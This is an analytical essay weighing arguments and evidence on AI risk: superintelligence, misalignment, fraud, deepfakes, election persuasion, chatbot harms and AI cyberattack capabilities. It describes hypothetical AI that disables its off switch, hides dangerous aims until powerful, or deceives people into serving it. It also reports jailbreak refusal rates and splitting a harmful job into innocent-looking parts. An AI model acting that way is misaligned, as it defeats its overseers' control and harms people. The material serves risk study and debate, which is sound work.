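### Whether superintelligence is a coherent idea

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that different species can't be measured on a single scale of intelligence, so they reject the common picture of a ladder with animals at the bottom, people higher up and AI eventually far above them. They prefer to ask about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and technology allow them to change the climate.

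On this account, AI is another tool that makes people more powerful, so it should be compared with people who use it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to far outperform such people at relatively few real-world tasks. They accept that chess is one of them, because a player can do little better than copy the computer's moves. But they think chance limits how well anyone can forecast elections, and that people are already close to that limit. They also predict that AI won't be much better than such people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

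The AI Futures Project answers with a joke paper from 2017 that uses the same reasoning to "prove" that no machine can be larger than a person. Size is hard to define too. People may disagree about whether a 40-foot snake that is six inches wide is bigger than a person, but nobody doubts that a jumbo jet is. Similarly, it may be pointless to ask whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but both were clearly more intelligent than a tree shrew.

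The group also sees no reason to expect forecasting to stop improving at today's human level. The psychologist Philip Tetlock identified people who forecast much better than others, and teams with better methods later improved on individuals. Someone writing in 1980 might have thought that professional pundits were as good as forecasters could get. But gradual improvement in the past does not show that runaway improvement will follow. The reader who raised the point about learner drivers also noted that athletes keep breaking records by ever smaller margins.

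The jumbo jet example is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is incoherent, but a weaker answer to the argument about power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, so they mainly dispute the fourth premise rather than the first. They think people can prevent even very capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, but are pessimistic about making systems safe once they have it. Supporters of the third view are pessimistic about limiting AI's power, so they work mostly on its aims.

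The AI Futures Project agrees that limited access and close monitoring can work while AI is near the human level. It compares relying on them once AI is more capable to using a good password against Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. A good password stops ordinary thieves, but a spy agency can find another way in. Intelligence agencies therefore also check the loyalty of their own staff, which is like making sure an AI system has the right aims.

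The comparison with Mossad is partly circular. Mossad already has money, equipment and trained agents, while a new AI system starts with whatever access its developer gives it. It is harder to know whether developers would keep that access narrow, since broader access makes a system much more useful.

### Whether the risk is too speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They call a risk speculative if it may turn out to be zero and further research could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, then resolved the question with more measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nuclear war, where much of the uncertainty comes from events that have not happened yet.

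They think catastrophic misalignment is like the asteroid because it depends on assumptions that researchers can test. One is that companies would give important decisions to a system that interprets instructions too literally. Another is that a system could hide a dangerous aim until it had enough power. They regard such deception as an important engineering problem, but think researchers can tackle it by examining a model's inner workings and using other AI systems to detect it. This is an objection to the second and third premises, since it casts doubt on whether dangerous aims would arise and survive testing.

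The AI Futures Project rejects the distinction. Forecasts of nuclear war also depend on unknown facts, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or lower, and another quarter put it at 40% or higher. The group also points out that nobody has a precise model of how AI will affect social trust, yet Narayanan and Kapoor treat harm to social trust as a priority.

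The AI Futures Project's second reply is that a speculative risk can still deserve urgent action. In early March 2020, some people doubted that Covid-19 would become a global disaster because that prediction rested on unproven assumptions. They would have done better to act on their best estimate. The Project chose an example where the alarm was justified, and it acknowledges that others, such as the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, came to nothing. It claims only that people who are very uncertain should not act as if they were certain of safety.

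The asteroid YR4 supports that reply better than Narayanan and Kapoor intended. It was a speculative risk by their definition, and astronomers responded by studying it closely. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a leading goal, so they don't advise anyone to ignore misalignment. The remaining disagreement is over expensive or restrictive measures, such as limiting who can build advanced AI. A speculative risk isn't necessarily small, but it should be studied before such measures are imposed if research can produce an answer in time.

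### Whether AI needs a body

O'Neil disputes the fourth premise on the grounds that agents have no bodies to attack anyone with. Stuxnet had no body, yet it damaged uranium enrichment equipment by controlling the machines that ran it. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, an AI system needs some channel of influence, which might be a software tool, an organisation's procedures or a person who acts on its advice. Even a system that only produces text can affect the world if people rely on what it writes.

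O'Neil still identifies a real limit. Computers need electricity, repairs and replacement chips, and people do much of the work of providing them. A system that killed everyone before it had robots and factories able to maintain themselves would soon stop running. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI faces more obstacles in industrial work than in office work. Yudkowsky and Soares's story solves this problem with microscopic self-copying factories, which are among its least certain inventions.

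An AI system could also keep people alive and pay or deceive them into working for it. Its lack of a body therefore makes rapid extinction harder to cause, but protects much less against a gradual takeover in which people keep operating the machines.

Because an AI agent needs a channel to act through, limiting its access can protect people no matter how capable it is. These limits work only if the agent can't gain broader permissions by stealing a password or persuading an employee to help.

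### Whether AI needs a motive

Cashmore (2026) argues in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?* that people imagine machines rising against humanity because they attribute human emotions and drives to machines. The biophysicist Gregory Stock gives another reason for doubt in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book. He argues that a future AI would have no need to get rid of people because they are so useful. Both arguments bear on the third premise.

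An AI could resist being switched off without hating anyone. The agent with the off switch disables it because that raises its expected score, just as a chess program protects its queen because that helps it win. Yudkowsky and Soares say a program "wants" to win only in this limited sense. Cashmore answers his own question with an evolutionary argument. A living thing can survive without consciously wanting to, and AI systems that changed their own code and competed for resources might likewise develop a tendency towards self-preservation. That could happen only if the systems varied and the more persistent versions spread, so the argument applies much less to a model whose developer controls every copy.

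Stock's argument depends on people remaining useful, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they will. People can also die because they are in the way of something else. Stock allows that within 200 years people might seem like ants to a superintelligence, which could dispose of them without meaning to, though he doesn't believe the doomsday scenarios.

The objection is right that intelligence does not automatically create a desire to rule. A system that answers a question and stops may have no reason to resist anyone. But developers are deliberately building agents that keep pursuing a goal when something goes wrong, and that persistence causes the problem described in the third premise.

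### From losing control to extinction

All four premises could be true without everyone dying. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people live all over the world in very different conditions, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why no group would survive and adapt. MIRI's explanation is that a superintelligence would take over the resources people need to live. That is possible if its aim is open-ended, but a system with a more limited aim might leave people alive with no control over their future, which would still be an existential catastrophe.

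Events before then could also prevent it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the company does no real safety testing of Sable, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and nobody suspects a machine of starting the plague. Kraus finds these assumptions unrealistic even for 2025. Earlier accidents could frighten people into acting, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humanity responds well to shocks.

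The argument is also hard to test. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) consider Yudkowsky and Soares's book the closest thing to a standard case for AI catastrophe, and their main complaint is that it can't be falsified. Yudkowsky and Soares think that results from an AI weak enough to test safely won't carry over to one that could kill everyone, because the two are too different. If they are right, good behaviour by today's systems is little comfort, and a failure that would settle the question might come too late for anyone to learn from it.

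Kraus replies that they don't make clear why they expect such a sudden jump in ability. That jump would make earlier safety tests a poor guide. If abilities rose in smaller steps, researchers could test each generation of AI before building the next, and would have a better chance of finding a dangerous aim while people could still switch the system off.

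## Is AI making life online worse?

Nobody can test a superintelligence yet, but people have used general-purpose AI on the internet since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If AI makes the internet's familiar harms much worse, as Schneier, Sanders and Bales fear, the records of police forces, charities and election researchers should already show some sign of it. But it is hard to tell how much of the recorded harm criminals and propagandists would have done without AI.

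### Fraud with cloned voices and faces

A thief can copy someone's voice from a short recording, such as a video on social media, then phone that person's grandmother and beg for bail money. *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. Thieves can fake faces too. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent thieves about $25 million after a video call in which the company's finance chief and other colleagues were all fakes.

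The FBI first counted AI-related complaints separately in its figures for 2025. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that 22,364 complaints, about 2% of the total, referred to AI and involved losses of more than $893 million.

The average loss in these AI-related complaints was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all internet crime. AI did not necessarily cause the difference. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI. The average loss across all investment complaints that year was about $118,000.

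The FBI warns that the $893 million figure may be too low, and victims who never suspect a cloned voice won't report one. The figure could also be too high, because complaints that refer to AI may include fake investments that only claimed to use AI for trading.

Nobody can say how fast AI-related fraud has grown, because 2025 was the first year it was counted. But total reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. AI-related losses would account for only about a fifth of that rise, even if they were all new that year and would not have happened without AI.

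The FBI's figures for different types of crime are mixed. Losses to investment fraud grew by about the same amount in each of the last two years, $2.0 billion in 2024 and $2.1 billion in 2025. Business email compromise, where using AI to imitate a boss ought to be very useful, cost $2.9 billion in 2023 and $3.0 billion in 2025. Complaints about phishing and spoofing, in which criminals pose as a trusted sender, fell by 36% from 2023 to 2025. But losses to people impersonating government officials nearly doubled in 2025, from $406 million to $798 million, after barely changing the year before. Cloned voices and fluent emails may have contributed to that increase, but the figures don't show how much.

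AI clearly helps some thieves, but it could be involved in half of reported losses only if the FBI had failed to identify more than nine tenths of the AI-related ones.

### Sexual deepfakes and abuse imagery

Making a convincing fake nude used to take skill with photo-editing software. Now a teenager can upload an ordinary photograph of a classmate to a "nudify" app and get a fake nude in seconds. In a 2025 survey by Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, about 1 in 17 American teenagers and young adults said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them.

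The largest known episode began in late December 2025, when users of X found that the platform's chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate includes pictures of people in underwear or swimwear and doesn't show how many of the people had consented.

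The best-known figures on child abuse imagery come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed. Its analysts found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024 (The Star, *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*, 2026). The videos often included real, recognisable children (IWF, *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels*, 2026). They also tended to be more extreme, with 65% in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other abuse videos (Jacques, *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, 2026).

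The rise is much smaller when still images are included. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 AI images and videos combined, up 14%. That implies a 2024 total of about 7,000, nearly all still images, compared with about 4,600 still images in 2025. If the charity counted the same way in both years, still images fell by about a third while videos rose sharply. Offenders seem to have moved to video as the tools improved.

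AI material is also a small part of what the Internet Watch Foundation finds. The charity confirmed 311,610 reports of abuse material in 2025, about 20,000 more than the year before, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 491 reports with realistic AI imagery in 2025, up from 193. AI therefore appeared in about 0.16% of the confirmed reports and accounted for about 300 of the 20,000 increase. These shares are probably too low, because analysts can miss AI images that look real and never see the ones people keep to themselves.

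The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received more than a million reports connected with AI in 2025, but that total is misleading. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that most of the reports came from Amazon, which had found abuse images in data it had gathered to train its models. Those images already existed, so the reports are almost no help in estimating how much new material people made with AI.

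AI's contribution is easier to isolate in fake images of real girls than in fraud, because such an image often would not exist if nobody had built the tool. Counting the images also leaves out most of what happens to each girl. Her classmates may share the picture for years, whether or not they know it's fake.

### What happened to the "AI elections"

Many people expected AI to disrupt the 2024 elections. According to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, the World Economic Forum named AI-powered misinformation the world's greatest short-term threat. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) describes experts' warnings that deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud could flood voters in the United States. In January 2024, a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in their primary.

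There was less AI-generated misinformation in 2024 than expected. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, concluded that AI did not play an outsized role in spreading misinformation that year, and that people still relied mainly on older tricks such as misrepresented photographs. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the election-related misinformation its fact-checkers had rated on its platforms.

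Kapoor and Narayanan reached a similar view in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* (2024). In half of the cases, nobody was trying to deceive anyone. For example, some campaigns had used AI to translate a speech. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made the deceptive deepfakes cheaply without AI. Their sample came from a list compiled by journalists, so it would have missed fakes that spread unnoticed in private messages.

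A much more dangerous fake appeared in Ireland in October 2025, a few days before the presidential election. The video imitated the national broadcaster's news and showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She won with about 63% of the vote. The fake was exposed quickly and the race wasn't close, so this was an easy test of whether an election can withstand such a video.

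American campaigns then adopted AI openly. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found close to 300 AI-generated ads, backed by more than $187 million, before the midterm elections of November 2026. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* puts the 2024 figure at about $50,000. That comparison probably exaggerates the growth, because the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) called counting AI ads a new line of analysis only in May 2026. The $187 million also didn't all pay for deepfakes. Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026) explains that some of the ads only used AI to improve the pictures.

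Some were full deepfakes. One Republican ad appeared to show James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, reading his old social media posts aloud. He had written the posts but never filmed the video, and the label "AI generated" was in small type in a corner, according to The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026).

Talarico won. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the spending on AI ads supported Republicans, many of whom lost. But the headline's claim is unproven. Talarico might have won by a larger margin without the ads, and the article relies on strategists' opinions. Earlier in the year, strategists and experts had told Reuters that such ads appeared to be effective, but neither group had measured the ads' effect.

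Experiments on ordinary political advertising are a better guide to how well AI ads work. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver*, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) pooled 59 experiments and found that seeing an ad moved people's voting intentions by less than one percentage point on average. The default assumption should be that AI ads work about as well as other political ads.

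AI makes posts easier to write, but foreign governments still had trouble finding an audience for them. CNA describes a Russian operation that used more than 50 fake accounts to publish over 150,000 posts on X, and three groups of accounts linked to China whose posts mostly attracted attention from within their own circles.

Voters can also get false information when they ask chatbots about an election. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an audit in which chatbots' accuracy on when, where and how to vote was usually 92% to 95%, with worse results in Spanish. It also cites a survey in which 8% of American adults had asked a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each of them had asked one question about how to vote, less than 1% of adults would have received a wrong answer. That share would grow if more people relied on chatbots, and it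 could matter in a close race.

Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, thinks the greater danger is a slow loss of trust, because people who know that fakes exist can dismiss real evidence as fake. KPBS cites a survey in which about 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the election. Some of that concern may come from warnings about deepfakes rather than the deepfakes themselves. Election results would not reveal a loss of trust, and trust in American institutions was falling long before chatbots were widely available.

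### How well AI persuades

Unlike an ad, a chatbot can reply to the person it is trying to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion With Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and other researchers had 19 AI models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. The models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with factual claims. Training and instructions that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

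Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a person, without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, so the researchers could subtract any change unrelated to persuasion. Some of the human persuaders were recruited at random and could win only a £10 bonus. The others, who included debaters, could win up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

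| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to short replies at human speed, the AI only tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

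The researchers also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years increased it by 7 pence.

These effects mostly wore off. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, typically ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to too little to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new gift. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, but even a small effect so long after a single conversation is unusual.

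A campaign would find voters much harder to persuade than these participants, who were recruited through a company called Prolific. They had agreed to take part and were paid to read what the other side of the conversation wrote, for a median of 14 minutes. Most people delete campaign texts. Suppose a campaign messages a million voters and 2% stay for a full conversation. If the conversation moves each of those 20,000 people by 1.9 points in the long run, the average shift across the million is 0.02 × 1.9 = 0.038 points. The 2% is invented, but a campaign would struggle to get anywhere near 100%.

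People also hold firmer views about candidates in a famous race than about policy details. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US presidential election. The larger effect was about 4 points on a 100-point scale, among likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot. In a real campaign, both sides would have chatbots.

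A company could get around the problem of reach by quietly biasing its own model's answers. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, so the company wouldn't need to persuade anyone to start a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues note that such a company would gain influence even if every campaign had equal access to its model. These experiments show that chatbots can persuade people, but not that anyone has used them to change an election.

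### Dependence, delusion and suicide

The most distressing accusations against AI companies also arise from people confiding in chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide in February 2024. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an intense emotional and sexual relationship. The company and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others in January 2026.

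The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI. They say ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says he was suicidal before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

Both accounts of the transcripts could be accurate, because a chatbot can give out a helpline number in one message and do harm in the next. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which makes them pleasant to talk to but can be dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. But lawsuits bring out the worst cases, since anyone a chatbot talked out of suicide would have no reason to sue.

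In October 2025, OpenAI published figures on ChatGPT users in distress. In a given week, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% expressed suicidal intent and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. With more than 800 million weekly users, that meant about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others.

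These figures are rates among users, so they don't measure the effect of using ChatGPT. The same 0.15% could come from a chatbot that makes people suicidal or from one that comforts people who already were. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, about 1,400 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide every week even if the product were harmless, and many more would be thinking about it. The Australian Psychological Society quotes OpenAI's remark that mental ill-health is "universally present in human societies", which is true and also in OpenAI's interest to say.

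To measure a chatbot's effect, researchers have to compare similar people who use it differently. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that a short conversation with a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as one with a person, and more than watching online videos. That is a real benefit, but people who feel less lonely for an afternoon could still have fewer friends a year later.

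Longer trials are less encouraging. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues assigned 981 people to use text or voice versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. The people who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. Most surveys of teenagers and social media have the same weakness. Everyone in the trial also had a chatbot, so it could not show what would have happened without one.

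Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a model's behavior encouraged a relationship with its user, in trials with 3,532 people reported in *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships*. People found moderately relationship-seeking versions the most appealing and became most attached to them, but a month of use brought no discernible benefit to people's psychological health. This should worry anyone who expects companies to compete for intimacy, because the version users grow fondest of may not do them any good.

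Companies can reduce some of the danger. DIGIT reports that, according to OpenAI, experts the company consulted found 52% fewer undesirable answers from a new version of its model than from the previous one in conversations about suicide. OpenAI also said that 91% of the new version's answers in a separate test were acceptable. OpenAI designed and scored that test itself, and even if the result is accurate, a 9% failure rate is high for conversations about suicide.

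### Whether AI has outgrown the internet's harms

Sexual deepfakes and AI-generated videos of child abuse have clearly increased. AI-assisted fraud has probably increased too, but there is only one year of official figures, so nobody can measure by how much. The predicted disruption of elections has not appeared in two national votes in the United States, despite a great deal of spending.

AI does not account for most of the online harm in any available count. It features in about 4% of the losses reported to the FBI and a fraction of 1% of the abuse reports that the IWF confirms. Fake sexual images of ordinary people are the most likely exception. Before AI, people could share such images online, but few had the skill to make them. One chatbot produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, which suggests that AI may already produce most of these fakes.

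The harm from chatbots is the least understood. If chatbots seriously hurt one user in a thousand, that would be 800,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users alone, but a trial the size of Kirk's would include only three or four such people.

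## Does AI make mass attacks easier?

An attack on a hospital's computers or an engineered disease could hurt thousands of people at once, while scams and fake images mostly hurt people one at a time. AI can help both the people who plan such attacks and the people who defend against them, so the danger depends on which side gains more.

### The balance between attack and defence

Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals need 30 days to turn a newly announced software flaw into a working attack, and a hospital needs 20 days to install the fix, which leaves it 10 days to spare. AI then cuts the criminals' time to 5 days and the hospital's to 15. Both sides are faster, but the hospital is now exposed for 10 days whenever somebody announces a flaw.

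A hospital gains less from a new model than a criminal does, because the criminal can use it on the day it comes out, while the hospital has to check that a repair won't disturb equipment its patients rely on. Some of its machines may also be too old to repair. Slow diffusion therefore makes this danger worse by holding back defenders more than attackers, although Narayanan and Kapoor find it reassuring about jobs. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk.

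Defenders have advantages too. They can examine their own systems from the inside, and one fix to a popular program protects everyone who installs it. A large software company may therefore become safer while a small school that uses its products but installs fixes late becomes less safe.

### Simulated break-ins

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can break into simulated company networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from a first look at the network to full control of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulation. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A newer version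 of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts in May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

Those networks were small and weakly defended, with nobody watching for intruders and no penalty for models that set off alarms. AISI then spent five months building a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it.

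| Simulation | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, a second early simulation | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
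| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $11 an hour. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models designed experiments and built their own tools, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had not seen in its earlier simulations.

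The result has important limits, many of which Help Net Security reports in *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security team on duty, and unlike most companies' networks, it had no real users or cloud services. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, though they still had no login details.

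Other limits could make the result an underestimate. The model might have performed better with a bigger budget or a person guiding it, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, said the findings did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* also reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

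AISI estimates the speed of progress from the longest task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. The revision raised the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not determine by how much, because it had only six tasks of eight hours or more and the models solved nearly all of them.

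### OpenAI's Critical level

AI developers set their own thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* prohibits releasing a model that reaches the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, since the model could do damage before its release.

OpenAI rates a model Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It confirmed the rating on 1 September, making Astra the first model it had placed at that level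 (*Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough to release the model, but at first limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow.

OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the tests and sells the product, so outside evidence matters. Constantin reports that AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. Tests on real software and hardware by Irregular, a security company, gave more mixed evidence. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 63% of the challenges labelled Easy, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges and Sol solved 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, Elite. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones (30%), so the labels are a rough guide to difficulty.

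OpenAI also tested whether people could trick Astra into helping with forbidden hacking. The model refused 91.5% of such requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including software that looks for suspicious behaviour across conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless expect safeguards inside models to remain brittle. Their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that an attacker can divide a harmful job into parts that each look innocent, so that nothing the model is given reveals the overall purpose.

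### Attacks on real organisations

Criminals are already using AI to break into organisations. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warns about a free tool that connects to an AI model and carries out much of a break-in by itself. Attackers have used it since at least August 2026 against banks, governments, hospitals and energy companies. Some gained high-level access less than three hours after choosing a target.

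The attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another case, they compromised a backup service and gained access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. The FBI says the tool lets people with little technical skill run complex attacks on several targets at once. These cases are stronger evidence that AI helps attackers than any simulation is, though some of the attackers would probably have broken in somewhere with older tools.

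The Jakarta Post also reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. According to Engadget, this was the Department for Work and Pensions, and some of its online services were down for days.

AI can be blamed for failures it may not have caused. In the same few days of November 2026 that the FBI published its warning, Microsoft's office software failed, a rare nationwide order grounded American flights for hours, and customers had trouble using several large US banks. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that no evidence linked these failures to the tool and that technical faults explained several of them.

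None of the known attacks comes close to a global catastrophe. Victims have lost money, privacy and access to services, all familiar harms of the internet. Disabling hospitals or electricity across whole countries could do far more damage, but a break-in at a company does not show that attackers could do that or keep the power off for long.

### What defenders have gained

The same abilities help people find and repair flaws. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which competing AI systems searched widely used software for flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems found 54 of them and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. AISI reports that defenders have since made significant advances in finding flaws with newer models. During one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra came across two previously unknown flaws,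 which the company was reporting to the software's maintainers.

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding software flaws. Anyone could download them, including criminals, yet they became mainly defensive tools because defenders paid for their development and had better access to the systems they tested. This history is a good reason to doubt that AI models able to find flaws must help attackers more than defenders. It is less reassuring about models that can also plan and carry out the rest of an attack, which the older tools could not do.

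Defenders also have to install the repairs. Haigh advised organisations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days, and to disconnect old systems that they cannot repair or monitor. He acknowledged that none of his advice was new, so many organisations have presumably had years to follow it and have not. The FBI has begun a 90-day campaign to help organisations defend themselves (Otto, 2026, *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*). A campaign can spread advice in that time, but a poor hospital would struggle to replace its computers.

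So far the evidence suggests that AI helps well-funded defenders a great deal and poorly funded ones much less, while it helps attackers of every kind.

### Biological weapons

A biological attack is the clearest way misuse of AI could kill a large part of humanity. It is much harder to study than hacking, because researchers can't let a model attempt a real attack. They can instead give people harmless tasks that require similar skills.

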